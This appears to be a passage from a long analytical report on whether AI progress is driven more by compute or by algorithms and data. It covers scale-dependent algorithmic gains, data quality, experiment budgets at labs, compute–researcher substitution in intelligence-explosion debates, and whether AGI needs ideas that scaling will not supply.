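|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Chinchilla rule | 3.7× | 16% |
| All other improvements studied | 2.6× | 12% |
| Together | about 3,360× | 100% |

This is still short of 22,000 by a factor of 6.5, and better data could account for some of the gap. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, however, all these improvements together gave only about a 20-fold gain. That is less than the 32-fold gain that computers would have made in ten years under Moore's law, taken as a doubling every two years.

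The 352-fold figure should be treated with caution. The LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, according to Epoch AI, so Gundlach and colleagues extended the curve by about five orders of magnitude. They also tuned the LSTMs much less than the field has tuned transformers over the years, and better settings might narrow the gap or change how it grows. However, when they varied the difference between the two slopes by 25% in either direction, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

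### Who gets the credit?

If the value of an idea depends on scale, progress no longer splits neatly into a compute factor and an algorithm factor. Suppose, with round numbers, that a new method is worth 10 times the compute at 10¹⁷ FLOP and 100 times the compute at 10²¹ FLOP. A laboratory moves from the old method at 10¹⁷ FLOP to the new one at 10²¹. To match the result, the old method would need 10²³ FLOP, so effective compute has grown a millionfold. How much of that comes from the new method depends on the order of events:

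- If the laboratory buys the chips first, they contribute a factor of 10,000. The new method then contributes 100, which is a third of the gain in logarithms.
- If it adopts the method first, the method contributes a factor of 10, or a sixth of the gain. The chips then contribute 100,000.

Both calculations are correct. The laboratory needed both changes to get the full gain.

Researchers had developed the transformer by 2017, and laboratories then used it at ever larger scales. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, points out that the 2024 measurement method would count the transformer's growing advantage as new algorithmic progress every year, even if nobody had improved the algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. The series' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but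 stays at twice that of ordinary transformers.

The same engineering work can also be counted as both algorithmic progress and growth in compute. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed in 2025 that algorithms were improving about fourfold a year. Byrnes, who says he has no experience of training language models, suspects that this includes some double counting. Suppose a laboratory runs its chips at 60% utilisation and then buys more. Utilisation drops to 40% because the larger network is harder to coordinate, and the laboratory's engineers later restore it to 60%. The laboratory could call their work a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain, but if it also counts the new chips at 60% utilisation as growth in compute, it has counted the same improvement twice.

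Byrnes estimates that improvements to the learning algorithm since 2018, excluding the transformer and the Chinchilla rule, add up to perhaps a factor of ten, or about 30% a year. That is far below the usual estimates, but it also excludes data and the changes that let models handle much longer texts.

### The contribution of data

Better data may explain much of what people call algorithmic progress. Beren Millidge argues this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), although he thinks real changes to algorithms have recently begun to contribute more. Companies have replaced raw web pages with text they have heavily filtered, bought from experts or generated with other models. Epoch AI notes that Surge AI, which supplies training data, had revenue of over $1 billion. Better data fits badly into the argument between Moravec and McCarthy because it is neither faster hardware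 nor a new theory of intelligence.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) tested the idea by training language models on combinations of recipes and text collections from different years. They chose one published recipe and one public collection for each year from 2019 to 2025. The recipes ran from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The oldest collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted, while the newest was selected using a program trained to pick out text likely to improve a model. They used up to 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and scored the models on ten fairly easy tests.

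| Replaced with the 2025 version | Gain per year | Gain over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Model recipe | 1.24× | 3.7× |
| Data | 1.51× | 12.0× |
| Both | 1.57× | about 15× |

The gain from the data was about three times the gain from the recipe. Patel and Han describe the two gains as mostly independent, because adding the two effects explains 88% of the variation in test scores. But if the compute savings were independent, changing both should have reduced compute about 44-fold, and the actual reduction was 15-fold. Much of the benefit of one change seems to disappear once the other is in place, at least at this scale and on these tests.

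How much a dataset appears to help depends heavily on the choice of tests. Models trained on the Pile, a later collection that includes scientific papers, computer code, legal opinions and patents, did worse than models trained on the Reddit links. Patel and Han think this is because the tests cover ordinary English text. The Pile might well have helped a model trained to write software.

They also warn against concluding that work on model design was unimportant. Many design changes save little compute in a small training run but stop a large one from breaking down. Data quality may also matter less for large models, since they have room to learn from mediocre text as well. The experiment used less than a thousandth of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3, so it could not test either point.

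Better data and distillation have also made models cheaper to run. MIRI's post cites another study led by Gundlach, which found that the price of achieving a given test score falls five- to tenfold a year. After allowing for cheaper hardware and stronger competition, the study estimated that better algorithms cut the price about threefold a year. Byrnes attributes most of that to distillation, because each new large model can be used to train a better small one. If AGI must by definition cost no more than a human, falling prices could allow a system that is too expensive at first to qualify fairly soon after it is built.

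### New methods on old machines

Another way to separate the effect of better algorithms from that of better hardware is to hold the hardware fixed. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke did this for chess by estimating how well a modern program would play on old computers. He used Stockfish 8, a conventional engine rated about 3,400 on modern hardware. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* reports that its rating was still about 3,000 with the compute of a 300-megahertz Pentium II, a home computer from 1997. A player rated 400 points higher is expected to score about ten points for every one the opponent scores.

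Hippke estimated that Stockfish would drop to Kasparov's level on a 100-megahertz 486, a home computer chip available in 1994. So with the right program, an ordinary computer could have matched the world champion three years before Deep Blue did. McCarthy was right that Deep Blue used far more computation than champion-level chess needed.

Hippke estimates the gain from better chess programs at two to three orders of magnitude of compute, or about ten years of hardware progress. The gain looks larger when measured against Deep Blue, which Moravec rated as equivalent to 3 million MIPS. A 100-megahertz 486 ran at roughly 70 MIPS, so the ratio is over 40,000. But Deep Blue's designers had not made the best use of its power, so this ratio reflects the room for improvement they left more than how fast programs improved in general.

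Chess is unusually favourable to old hardware, though. *Measuring hardware overhang* reports that chess programs based on neural networks lose more strength on slow machines than conventional ones do. Stockfish's developers also tested their changes by playing huge numbers of games on modern computers, so a programmer in 1994 could have run Stockfish but would have struggled to develop it.

Andrej Karpathy, a former research director at Tesla, did something similar for neural networks in 2022, when he rebuilt LeCun's 1989 network for reading postal codes. His *Deep Neural Nets* describes a network with only about 1,000 neurons, which learned from 7,291 images of 16 × 16 pixels. He then added methods invented since 1989, including dropout, Adam (a newer procedure for adjusting the weights) and random changes to the training images. These cut the errors on test images by 60%, according to a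 Chinese-language summary, Siji Weekly's *深度神经网络*.

The improved network took no longer to read a digit than the old one, so the 1989 network was not getting all it could from the compute used to run it. Chameleon Cloud's *Reproducing "Deep Neural Nets"* (2023), a set of teaching materials based on the experiment, asks students to improve the network without making it slower to read a digit. Karpathy's result is weaker evidence about training compute, because dropout and altered images usually require more passes through the data. His computer trained the network about 3,000 times faster than the original machine, so he could try one change after another.

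For language models, Epoch AI compares GPT-3, from 2020, with gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released in 2025. Training them took about the same amount of compute, but the newer model does far better on a broad test of knowledge. Epoch estimates that this corresponds to a two- to fivefold improvement a year. The comparison can't separate better algorithms from better data, and the training compute figures leave out the compute used by any larger models that helped produce the data.

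### GPT-2 for $73

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 on 32 of Google's TPUs for 168 hours. At $8 an hour for each, that cost:

32 × 168 × $8 ≈ $43,000

By early 2026 Karpathy could train a model of similar quality, called nanochat, in three hours on eight H100s for $73. Byrnes quotes these figures and offers a rough explanation of the 600-fold fall:

| Source of the saving | Factor | Share, in logarithms |
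|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 28% |
| Better learning algorithms | 5× | 25% |
| Programs that use the chips better | 2.5× | 14% |
| Better data | 8× | 33% |

Byrnes chose the factors so that they would multiply to 600. He took the hardware figure from Epoch AI's estimate of chip prices and made informed guesses at the rest. The data figure is plausible, since nanochat was trained on carefully selected educational text and GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The two models are also equal only on one set of reasoning and knowledge tests, for which educational text is good training data.

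If the split is about right, most of the saving came from something other than hardware. But Karpathy knew from the start what he was trying to reproduce and that it would work. The $73 covers only one successful run, not the seven years of other people's experiments that showed him which methods to use.

### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

Earlier GPT models each used roughly 100 times the training compute of the one before, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many people found it disappointing. GPT-5 followed in August and was clearly better, yet OpenAI probably trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, as Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* argues.

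GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher than GPT-4.5 on the scale used in *A Rosetta Stone*. With the average k of 0.168, OpenAI would have needed about 28 times as much training compute to get the same gain without changing its methods. This is one of the clearest recent cases of capability rising without a larger training run.

However, some of the saving in training is offset when the model is used. GPT-4.5 got most of its ability from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text. For GPT-5, OpenAI focused on post-training, which includes rewarding a model for solving problems after a long chain of thought. Epoch AI estimated in another study that the first reasoning models gained as much on some science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more pre-training compute. But reasoning models use much more compute for each answer, and GPT-5's score on the scale was measured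 with it reasoning at length.

Epoch AI expected the fall in training compute to be temporary, with OpenAI returning to larger runs once it had learned to scale up post-training. The estimate also covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development was on course to rise from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. GPT-5 therefore probably took more compute to develop than GPT-4.5 when experiments are included, even though its final run took less.

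## Is AI research short of computing power or of ideas?

OpenAI probably trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 because its researchers had found better methods, and finding those methods took experiments. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a laboratory that is waiting for a better method lacks ideas or has hundreds of them and too few chips to find out which ones work.

### Why small tests can mislead

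Researchers usually try a new method on a small model first because that takes less computing power, but the test can make the method look better or worse than it would be on a large model. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped to train GPT-4.5, says that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Other methods look useless until the model is large enough. Rewarding a model for solving problems by long reasoning would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, because a model earns no reward if it never solves a problem.

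How many ideas a laboratory can test depends heavily on how large a test must be to be reliable. Suppose its compute for experiments equals ten full-size training runs a year. It can try 10,000 ideas a year if tests at a thousandth of full size are reliable, but only 100 if they have to be a tenth of full size.

Josephson and his colleagues at the University of Chicago argue in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025) that the most valuable ideas have to be tested at large scale. They sorted improvements to language models into those that help at every scale and those that help only with a lot of compute, then tried several on a scaled-down GPT-2 with 165 million weights. Three improvements from the first group together cut the compute needed to reach a given error about 3.5-fold. Multi-query attention, which they put in the second group, did not reduce the compute needed for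 training. They attribute perhaps 99% of all past gains to the second group, mainly to the transformer.

The experiment only weakly supports this, because it tested a single model size, so it can't show how a method's value changes with size. Multi-query attention is also an awkward example because it saves memory, a benefit that a measure of training compute could miss even in a large model.

The transformer is a better case, and it partly contradicts Josephson. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates that all the experiments in the original transformer paper took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on one machine with eight graphics cards. At the speed DeepSeek got from each of its chips, one chip could repeat them in about 33 hours. The transformer's advantage was already large in small networks and grew with scale. Epoch AI reports that in experiments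 by Gundlach and colleagues, it was 6.3-fold over an LSTM at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26-fold at 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. So researchers could recognise a good idea with little compute, though they couldn't tell how good it would become.

### The compute behind 36 innovations

Barnett, who works at MIRI, listed 36 innovations that Meta and DeepSeek used in pre-training Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. For each, he went back to the paper that introduced it and added up the compute of the experiments reported there. He also estimated the speed of the hardware, because some methods need many chips for only a short time:

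| Innovation | Purpose | Compute for the experiments (FLOP) | Hardware speed (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding | Splits text into tokens | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 × 10¹³ |
| Transformer | Processes all tokens at once | 4 × 10¹⁹ | 8.5 × 10¹³ |
| FlashAttention | Computes attention with less data movement | 6.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ |
| ZeRO | Divides a training run's memory among chips | Negligible | 5 × 10¹⁶ |

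ZeRO took almost no compute to develop because it leaves the mathematics of training unchanged, so its inventors could show that it worked without training a model to the end. They did need a large cluster. A quarter of the 36 innovations used negligible compute for similar reasons.

About half of the innovations Barnett studied would have been possible if nobody had been allowed more compute than it took to train GPT-2, and about half if nobody had been allowed more than eight H100 chips. Barnett concludes that limits on compute alone probably wouldn't slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

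Barnett's totals leave out failed experiments, which may have used much more compute than the successes. This hardly matters for the transformer, because a hundred failed alternatives of the same size would have brought the total to about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than a hundred-thousandth of what xAI used for Grok 4. A more serious omission is the later work that showed which methods still helped in large models. Josephson expects this work to take a lot of compute, and the first paper on an idea often doesn't include it. Barnett also had no access to unpublished methods at companies such as OpenAI, and he left out post-training.

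Among innovations that used a meaningful amount of compute, the total used in experiments grew about 2.5-fold a year, much faster than chips became cheaper. If that continued, the median would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2028. But the largest training runs have grown about fivefold a year, so the published experiments have shrunk relative to the models that use their results. If ideas had to be tested near full size, we would expect experiments and training runs to grow at similar rates.

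### How OpenAI spends its compute

The companies' budgets give a different impression from Barnett's list. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's 2024 spending from press reports about documents the company had shown investors. OpenAI spent $1.8 billion on running models for users and $3 billion on training. It also reported $1 billion for research compute, but this was one year's share of a cost it had spread over several years. Epoch assumed two years and so counted $2 billion, which brought the total for training and research to $5 billion.

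Epoch then estimated what the final training runs of OpenAI's released models had cost. The largest was GPT-4.5, for which it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 an hour. For example:

60,000 chips × 120 days × 24 hours × $2 ≈ $346 million

The final runs together cost about $500 million, a tenth of the research and development total. The rest paid for experiments, generating training data, and models that OpenAI never released.

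Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, repeated the calculation for two Chinese companies that had disclosed their spending before selling shares to the public:

| Company | Period | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
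| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The Chinese totals are the companies' own figures, but the shares depend on Epoch's estimates of training compute. Experiments waste more chip time than final runs because jobs fail and chips sit idle between jobs, so experiments probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

These budgets show that experiments are expensive, but a laboratory that knew the right recipe in advance could skip most of them. Denain and Wu therefore expected companies behind the frontier, which can copy what works, to spend a larger share on final training runs. MiniMax did, but Z.ai did not. Excluding MiniMax's video models, whose training cost is very uncertain, lowers its share to about 12%.

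AI companies' spending can show how much they value compute relative to researchers. Ho and Whitfill of Epoch AI (*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, 2025) guess that 59% to 75% of the money for AI research goes on compute and the rest on researchers. If companies divide their budgets well, and two-thirds goes on compute, then 1% more compute adds about twice as much to research as 1% more researchers. This ratio holds only for small changes, so it can't be used to predict the effect of a sudden thousandfold rise in either.

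### What researchers said in 2022

Researchers gave a different answer when the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University surveyed them in 2022. CSET published the results in 2023 as *The Main Resource is the Human*, and the title states the conclusion. Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues (2024) describe the method in *Resource Democratization*. They collected addresses for about 27,000 US authors of papers in leading AI journals and conferences, and for about 3,900 people with AI jobs in industry. They received 410 complete and 123 partial responses, from under 2% of the people on their lists. Two-thirds of those who finished the survey worked at universities.

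Each person rated how important several factors had been to the success of their most significant recent project. Ninety percent chose "very" or "extremely" important for "specialized knowledge, talent, or skills", compared with 52% for "large amounts of compute" and 51% for "unique data". The wording favours talent, since hardly anyone would call their own skills unimportant, and a project can depend on compute without needing large amounts of it.

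Other questions are more informative because they made respondents choose. 52% said they would spend a doubled budget first on more researchers or engineers, and about a fifth said compute. Respondents had also abandoned projects more often for lack of data or people than for lack of compute, and 43% had never rejected a project because of compute. However, 76% had at least sometimes revised a project because they didn't have enough compute.

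The respondents gave less weight to talent when asked about the field as a whole. For the previous decade, 59% strongly agreed that more compute had driven progress, and 31% said the same of better algorithms. For the next decade, the figures were 40% for compute and 53% for algorithms. They answered a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and before the much larger training runs of the following years.

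The survey also describes typical researchers better than the few who build the largest models. Respondents who used more compute worried more about not having enough and more often made it their first priority. According to Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?*, the leading laboratories are short of compute for experiments, not of researchers. Both claims can be true, because a university group that studies small models may have all the chips it needs, while a company that trains the largest ones always has more experiments to run.

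Later evidence about the leading companies comes from much smaller groups. In 2025, for example, the forecasters Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo asked eight AI researchers how fast AI would progress if every researcher were as good as the best employee instead of the median one. The median guess was six times as fast. If that is right, talent is very scarce even where compute is also scarce.

### One set of figures, two answers

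A better test is how companies react when the price of one input changes. If compute becomes cheaper and companies buy much more of it per researcher, compute can probably replace some of the researchers' work. If they buy only a little more, each researcher probably needs a fairly fixed amount.

Whitfill and Wu estimated the elasticity of substitution, σ, in this way. In their model, a fall in the price of compute relative to wages raises compute per researcher by the same factor to the power σ. They got 2.58 when they counted raw compute and about zero when they counted experiments near the size of the largest model. The reason for the contradiction is easiest to see with round numbers:

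- Compute becomes 10 times cheaper relative to wages.
- Each researcher gets 100 times as much compute.
- The largest model takes 100 times as much compute to train.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily compute can replace researchers. When the price of raw compute fell tenfold, its use per researcher rose a hundredfold. Since 10² = 100, σ is 2 by this measure, which means compute replaces researchers easily. But σ is 0 if we count full-size experiments instead of raw compute. Such an experiment now takes 100 times as much compute at a tenth of the price, so it costs 10 times as much, yet each researcher can still run the same number of them.

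Neither calculation contains a mistake. Which one applies depends on whether researchers must test ideas at close to full scale. Josephson and Barnett's evidence on this question conflicts.

Another problem with the near-zero figure is that Whitfill and Wu set research compute at a third of training compute throughout, which makes the number of full-size experiments constant by assumption. Once they hold training compute fixed in the regression, only the number of staff can vary. The estimate therefore shows little more than that companies didn't employ fewer people when wages rose relative to the price of compute, and growing companies would probably have kept hiring anyway.

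The assumed ratio is also far from a later estimate by Wu and Denain, which implies that in 2024 OpenAI spent about nine times as much on other research and development compute as on final training runs. An error in the ratio wouldn't change σ if it were the same factor every year, but there is no particular reason to expect that.

The higher figure is also uncertain. It falls to 1.49 if Whitfill and Wu use only data from 2020 onwards, and to 0.89 if they calculate the price of compute differently. They describe the results as qualitatively similar, but a figure below 1 means that a fixed amount of compute eventually limits progress.

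### A thousand times more thinking

The difference matters most if AI systems begin to do AI research, since they could multiply the amount of thinking much faster than factories can produce chips. Economists call the formula that Whitfill and Wu use a CES function, for constant elasticity of substitution. With compute fixed at 1 and equal weights on both inputs, it becomes:

F = [½ + ½Lʳ]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

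Here L is the amount of thinking and F is the resulting research effort, both equal to 1 at the start. Suppose L rises to 1,000.

If substitution is easy, with σ = 2, then r is ½. The square root of 1,000 is 31.6, the average of 31.6 and 1 is 16.3, and the square of that is 266. Research effort therefore rises 266-fold with the same number of chips.

If substitution is hard, with σ = 0.5, then r is −1. The average of 1 and 1/1,000 is 0.5005, and 1 divided by that is just under 2. A thousand times as much thinking therefore doesn't quite double research effort, and no further increase in thinking would more than double it.

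Between these cases, small differences in σ have large effects:

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the thinking | Effort with unlimited thinking |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 266 | No limit |
| 1 | 32 | No limit |
| 0.91 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0.83 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |

Epoch AI used this formula to argue against a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own algorithms ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. It pointed to a 2014 estimate of about 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. It argued that, with that value, the process would die out before algorithms became ten times as efficient.

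Tom Davidson replied in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the figures from manufacturing imply an absurdly low limit on the speed of software progress. At σ = 0.71, even an unlimited number of perfect researchers could not make progress six times as fast as today. He finds any limit below 10 times implausible, because such researchers could design better experiments, stop bad ones early, rely more on small ones and make every program in the laboratory run faster. Most of these options have no equivalent in a washing machine factory. He therefore puts σ between 0.83 and 1.

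This is mostly an appeal to intuition, as Davidson partly accepts when he says that a sceptic could believe in a low limit. His objections to using the manufacturing data are stronger. The manufacturing studies typically cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital changed about twofold, not a thousandfold. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. And companies usually substitute between labour and capital more easily over longer periods, because they have time to reorganise. Davidson expects fast-thinking AI researchers to reorganise their work in days or weeks.

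He also argues that experiments need less compute as algorithms improve. If a new method halves the compute needed to train a model of a given quality, the same chips can run twice as many experiments with such models. This helps only if those models are still worth studying. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the largest model and the experiments more efficient in the same proportion, so the number of experiments possible near the frontier stays the same.

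Davidson replies that the world has been able to run fewer and fewer near-frontier experiments over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the supply of chips. If such experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it didn't. Josephson thinks Davidson overlooks how large a "small" experiment has become. A leading laboratory can test an idea on hundreds of H100s, which may be enough to reveal a method that works only at scale. On this view, compute still matters, but tests don't have to be near full size.

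This evidence doesn't rule out either view, and the two sides' forecasts differ less than their arguments do. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that AI systems will raise effective training compute 100,000-fold within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI, in its later essay on software progress, puts the chance of a similar jump at about 15%. It is doubtful partly because laboratories got much of their past algorithmic gain by using a few methods at larger scale, which they couldn't do with fixed training compute.

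### Does faster research feed on itself?

Even without a fixed limit, an intelligence explosion needs each improvement to make the next one come sooner. Ho and Whitfill express this as the returns to research, which equal 1 if doubling all the research ever done doubles the efficiency of algorithms. Progress speeds up if the returns are above 1, because better AI researchers produce improvements faster than improvements get harder to find, and slows down if they are below 1.

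They estimated the returns from growth at OpenAI between 2022 and 2025. Its spending on compute grew at a continuous rate of 1.3 a year (3.7-fold) and its staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold), while they assumed that algorithms improved at 1.1 (threefold). Two-thirds of the research budget went on compute, so they weighted compute by 0.67:

1.1 ÷ (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is close to 1, but it assumes compute grows along with thinking. If compute stays fixed and σ is 1, only the third of research effort that comes from thinking can grow, and the returns fall to about 0.32. With Epoch AI's more recent guess that algorithms improve tenfold a year, the same calculation gives about 0.67, which is still too low for an explosion.

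Davidson assumed the same σ in his earlier work but thought the returns were comfortably high enough. So the two sides disagree about how quickly ideas get harder to find, as well as about compute. Ho and Whitfill's inputs are rough and leave out all research done outside OpenAI. Academic research probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

### AI researchers need chips too

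AI systems that do research need computing power both to run and to carry out experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists a shortage of either kind as a possible bottleneck, along with shortages of human labour and training compute. Some of the researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* had already said that the cost of running AI agents might hold automation back, particularly if the agents ran their own machine learning experiments.

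The laboratory in the earlier overhang example shows how much this could matter. Its chips could run about 60,000 copies of an AGI. Suppose it employs 1,000 human researchers, each copy is as good as one of them, and all its chips were previously running experiments. Every chip that runs a copy is then unavailable for experiments:

| Share of chips running AI researchers | Researchers, human and AI | Research effort if σ = 2 | Research effort if σ = 0.5 |
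|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 7,000 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 50% | 31,000 | 9.8 | 0.98 |

If thinking can easily replace compute, the laboratory should give half its chips or more to the AI researchers. If it can't, doing so would leave 31,000 researchers making slightly slower progress than the original 1,000. Even the larger gains may be overestimated, because many researchers working at once will duplicate one another's work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* allows for this by letting progress grow more slowly than research effort. If progress grew with the square root of effort, for example, the 9.8-fold gain would shrink to about threefold.

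AI systems have already made some discoveries of this kind. Whitfill and Wu cite AlphaEvolve, an AI agent from Google DeepMind. The company reports that the agent found improvements that cut the training time of language models by 1%. If algorithms improve threefold a year, they gain about 1% every three days, so the saving was useful but doesn't show that research had sped up.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, a broad measure of AI progress, has risen at a fairly steady rate since September 2024. If AI systems had greatly increased the amount of useful thinking over that time, and thinking could easily replace compute, the rise should have sped up. This is only weak evidence that compute is the constraint, because the rate could also have stayed steady if AI systems had so far added little to research. The case for a shortage of compute would be much stronger if laboratories could show that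 their AI systems did the work of many good researchers and the pace still didn't change.

Ho and Whitfill would prefer to settle the question with an experiment that gives researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and compares how much each group discovers. A university could afford to do this with small models, but it would still have to find out whether the discoveries work in large ones. Testing that properly takes as much compute as a leading company's largest training run, which few organisations have.

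## Does general intelligence need an idea that scaling will not supply?

A laboratory with enough chips to test any idea still needs someone to think of the right one. McCarthy made this point to Moravec in 1976, and several prominent researchers now say something similar about large language models. They agree that more training compute will improve these models but doubt it will produce one that learns as people do.

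### Learning from little practice

Yann LeCun, who built the 1989 network that read postal codes, thinks language models are a dead end. He expects that the first AGIs may use deep learning but will not be language models, according to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026). One of his reasons is that text contains very little of what people learn by watching and handling things. Another is that a language model writes one token at a time. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can never get back. The chance that an answer of n tokens is right is then:

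(1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is right 37% of the time, and an answer of 10,000 tokens is right about once in 22,000 attempts.

LeCun also points out that a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. Ilya Sutskever, who helped to create AlexNet and co-founded OpenAI, discussed this example with Dwarkesh Patel in *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025). He thinks evolution might explain it, because people's ancestors needed good vision and movement for millions of years. Sutskever was fairly sure that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive. But evolution can't have prepared anyone for mathematics or programming, and people learn those with far less practice than models need. He concludes that people may have better learning methods.

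Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models resemble the first. He suspects that companies design some of their training exercises with the published tests in mind. That would help explain why a model can excel on a test but, when asked to fix a bug, introduce a second one and later bring back the first.

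François Chollet, who created the ARC-AGI tests, based his 2019 definition of intelligence on this distinction. With enough practice data, engineers can make a program skilled at almost any single task, so skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence. Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from his foundation, ARC Prize, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. By this definition, a system that could do every existing job would still not be an AGI if it needed a thousand times as much practice as a person to learn a new one.

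### How much compute would the missing idea need?

Sutskever describes 2012 to 2020 as an age of research and 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling, when companies could invest with little risk because scaling up the same recipe reliably improved results. He thinks there are now more companies than ideas. He doubts that another hundredfold increase in scale would transform the models, so he thinks the field has to return to research, "just with big computers".

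Sutskever thinks this research needs some compute but not the largest amount available. AlexNet was trained on two graphics cards, and he says no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64, which he puts at roughly two of today's. His company, Safe Superintelligence (SSI), has raised $3 billion. Patel objected that OpenAI reportedly spends $5–6 billion a year on experiments alone, and that researchers adopted the transformer only after it had worked at larger and larger scales. Sutskever agreed about the history but said that SSI has enough compute to show that a different approach works, partly because larger companies divide theirs among many projects.

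Sutskever's argument is hard to judge because he would not say what his ideas are, and his company depends on their being right. He also said that human neurons may do more computation than people think. If that computation is important for learning, a better method might still need much larger machines.

In *Foom and Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes argues that AI lacks a fairly simple learning algorithm that the human cortex already runs. The cortex consists of about 100 million similar units, and nobody knows how they work. The instructions for building the brain must fit into about 25,000 genes, which also specify the rest of the body. Yet brains that evolved on the African savannah invented farming and rockets without being redesigned.

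Byrnes thinks language models lack this algorithm because they get nearly all their ability from imitating human text. Children who grow up without a grammatical language invent one together, as deaf children in Nicaragua did. He doubts that a language model trained without grammatical language would do the same. One of his readers cited a 2017 experiment in which artificial agents developed signals with recognisable meanings. This is some evidence against his view, though those signals are much simpler than a human language.

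Byrnes had already estimated that one gaming card could probably run an AGI. Here he guesses that something like one card could also train it, with a thousandth of the compute OpenAI used for GPT-4. Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4 is 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, so this would be 2 × 10²² FLOP. In practice he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s. At about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each:

2 × 10²² ÷ 10¹⁶ = 2 million seconds, or 23 days

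That is close to his own guess of a couple of weeks. He thinks that once such a system does anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take between zero and 30 more person-years of work. If he is right, the world already has an enormous hardware overhang, and tens of thousands of groups could train the system once somebody published the method.

The cortex is good evidence that a better learning algorithm exists, but much weaker evidence about how much computation that algorithm needs on a chip, since a short program can take a very long time to run. The size of the genome also doesn't tell us how soon anyone will find the algorithm. Byrnes accepts this, and says he would not be surprised if an elegant idea took decades to discover. He doesn't argue in the essay for his claim that language models will never become AGIs.

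One of his readers noted that several designs quite unlike the transformer perform about as well as it does but no better, and took this as a sign that most gains come from scale. Another replied that the designs might all share the same flaw. A third pointed out that about 3 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly what a human brain does in a lifetime of learning, now costs around $200,000 and might cost $30,000 in five years. Many more people could then afford experiments on that scale, so even if the obstacle is a missing algorithm, cheaper hardware could lead somebody to find it.

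### The case for continuing to scale

Later language models have often done things that people said language models would never do. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that no model trained only on text, however large, would learn that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table. Chatbots were correctly answering questions about situations like this by 2023.

LeCun's formula for errors also fits reasoning models poorly. It assumes that a model never recovers from a mistake, but these models often notice one and go back. They write tens of thousands of tokens and usually do better on hard problems when they write more. In this case, using more compute to run the model overcame a limit that he had blamed on the design.

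More compute was not enough on its own, though. Researchers also had to work out how to reward a model for solving problems by long reasoning. OpenAI, the company most closely associated with scaling, released the first model trained this way in 2024. ARC Prize (2025) considers reasoning systems as important as the invention of language models. LeCun could cite them as evidence that scaling needed a new idea, though its supporters can reply that the laboratories found that idea when they needed it.

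The leaders of these companies don't deny that new ideas would help. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, said he would bet that there is an undiscovered architecture that improves on transformers as much as transformers improved on LSTMs. The quotation comes from *Sam Altman concedes that we need major breakthroughs beyond mere scaling* by Gary Marcus, a critic who takes it as a retreat from Altman's earlier statement that OpenAI knew how to build AGI. But Altman could believe that a better architecture exists without believing that AGI requires it.

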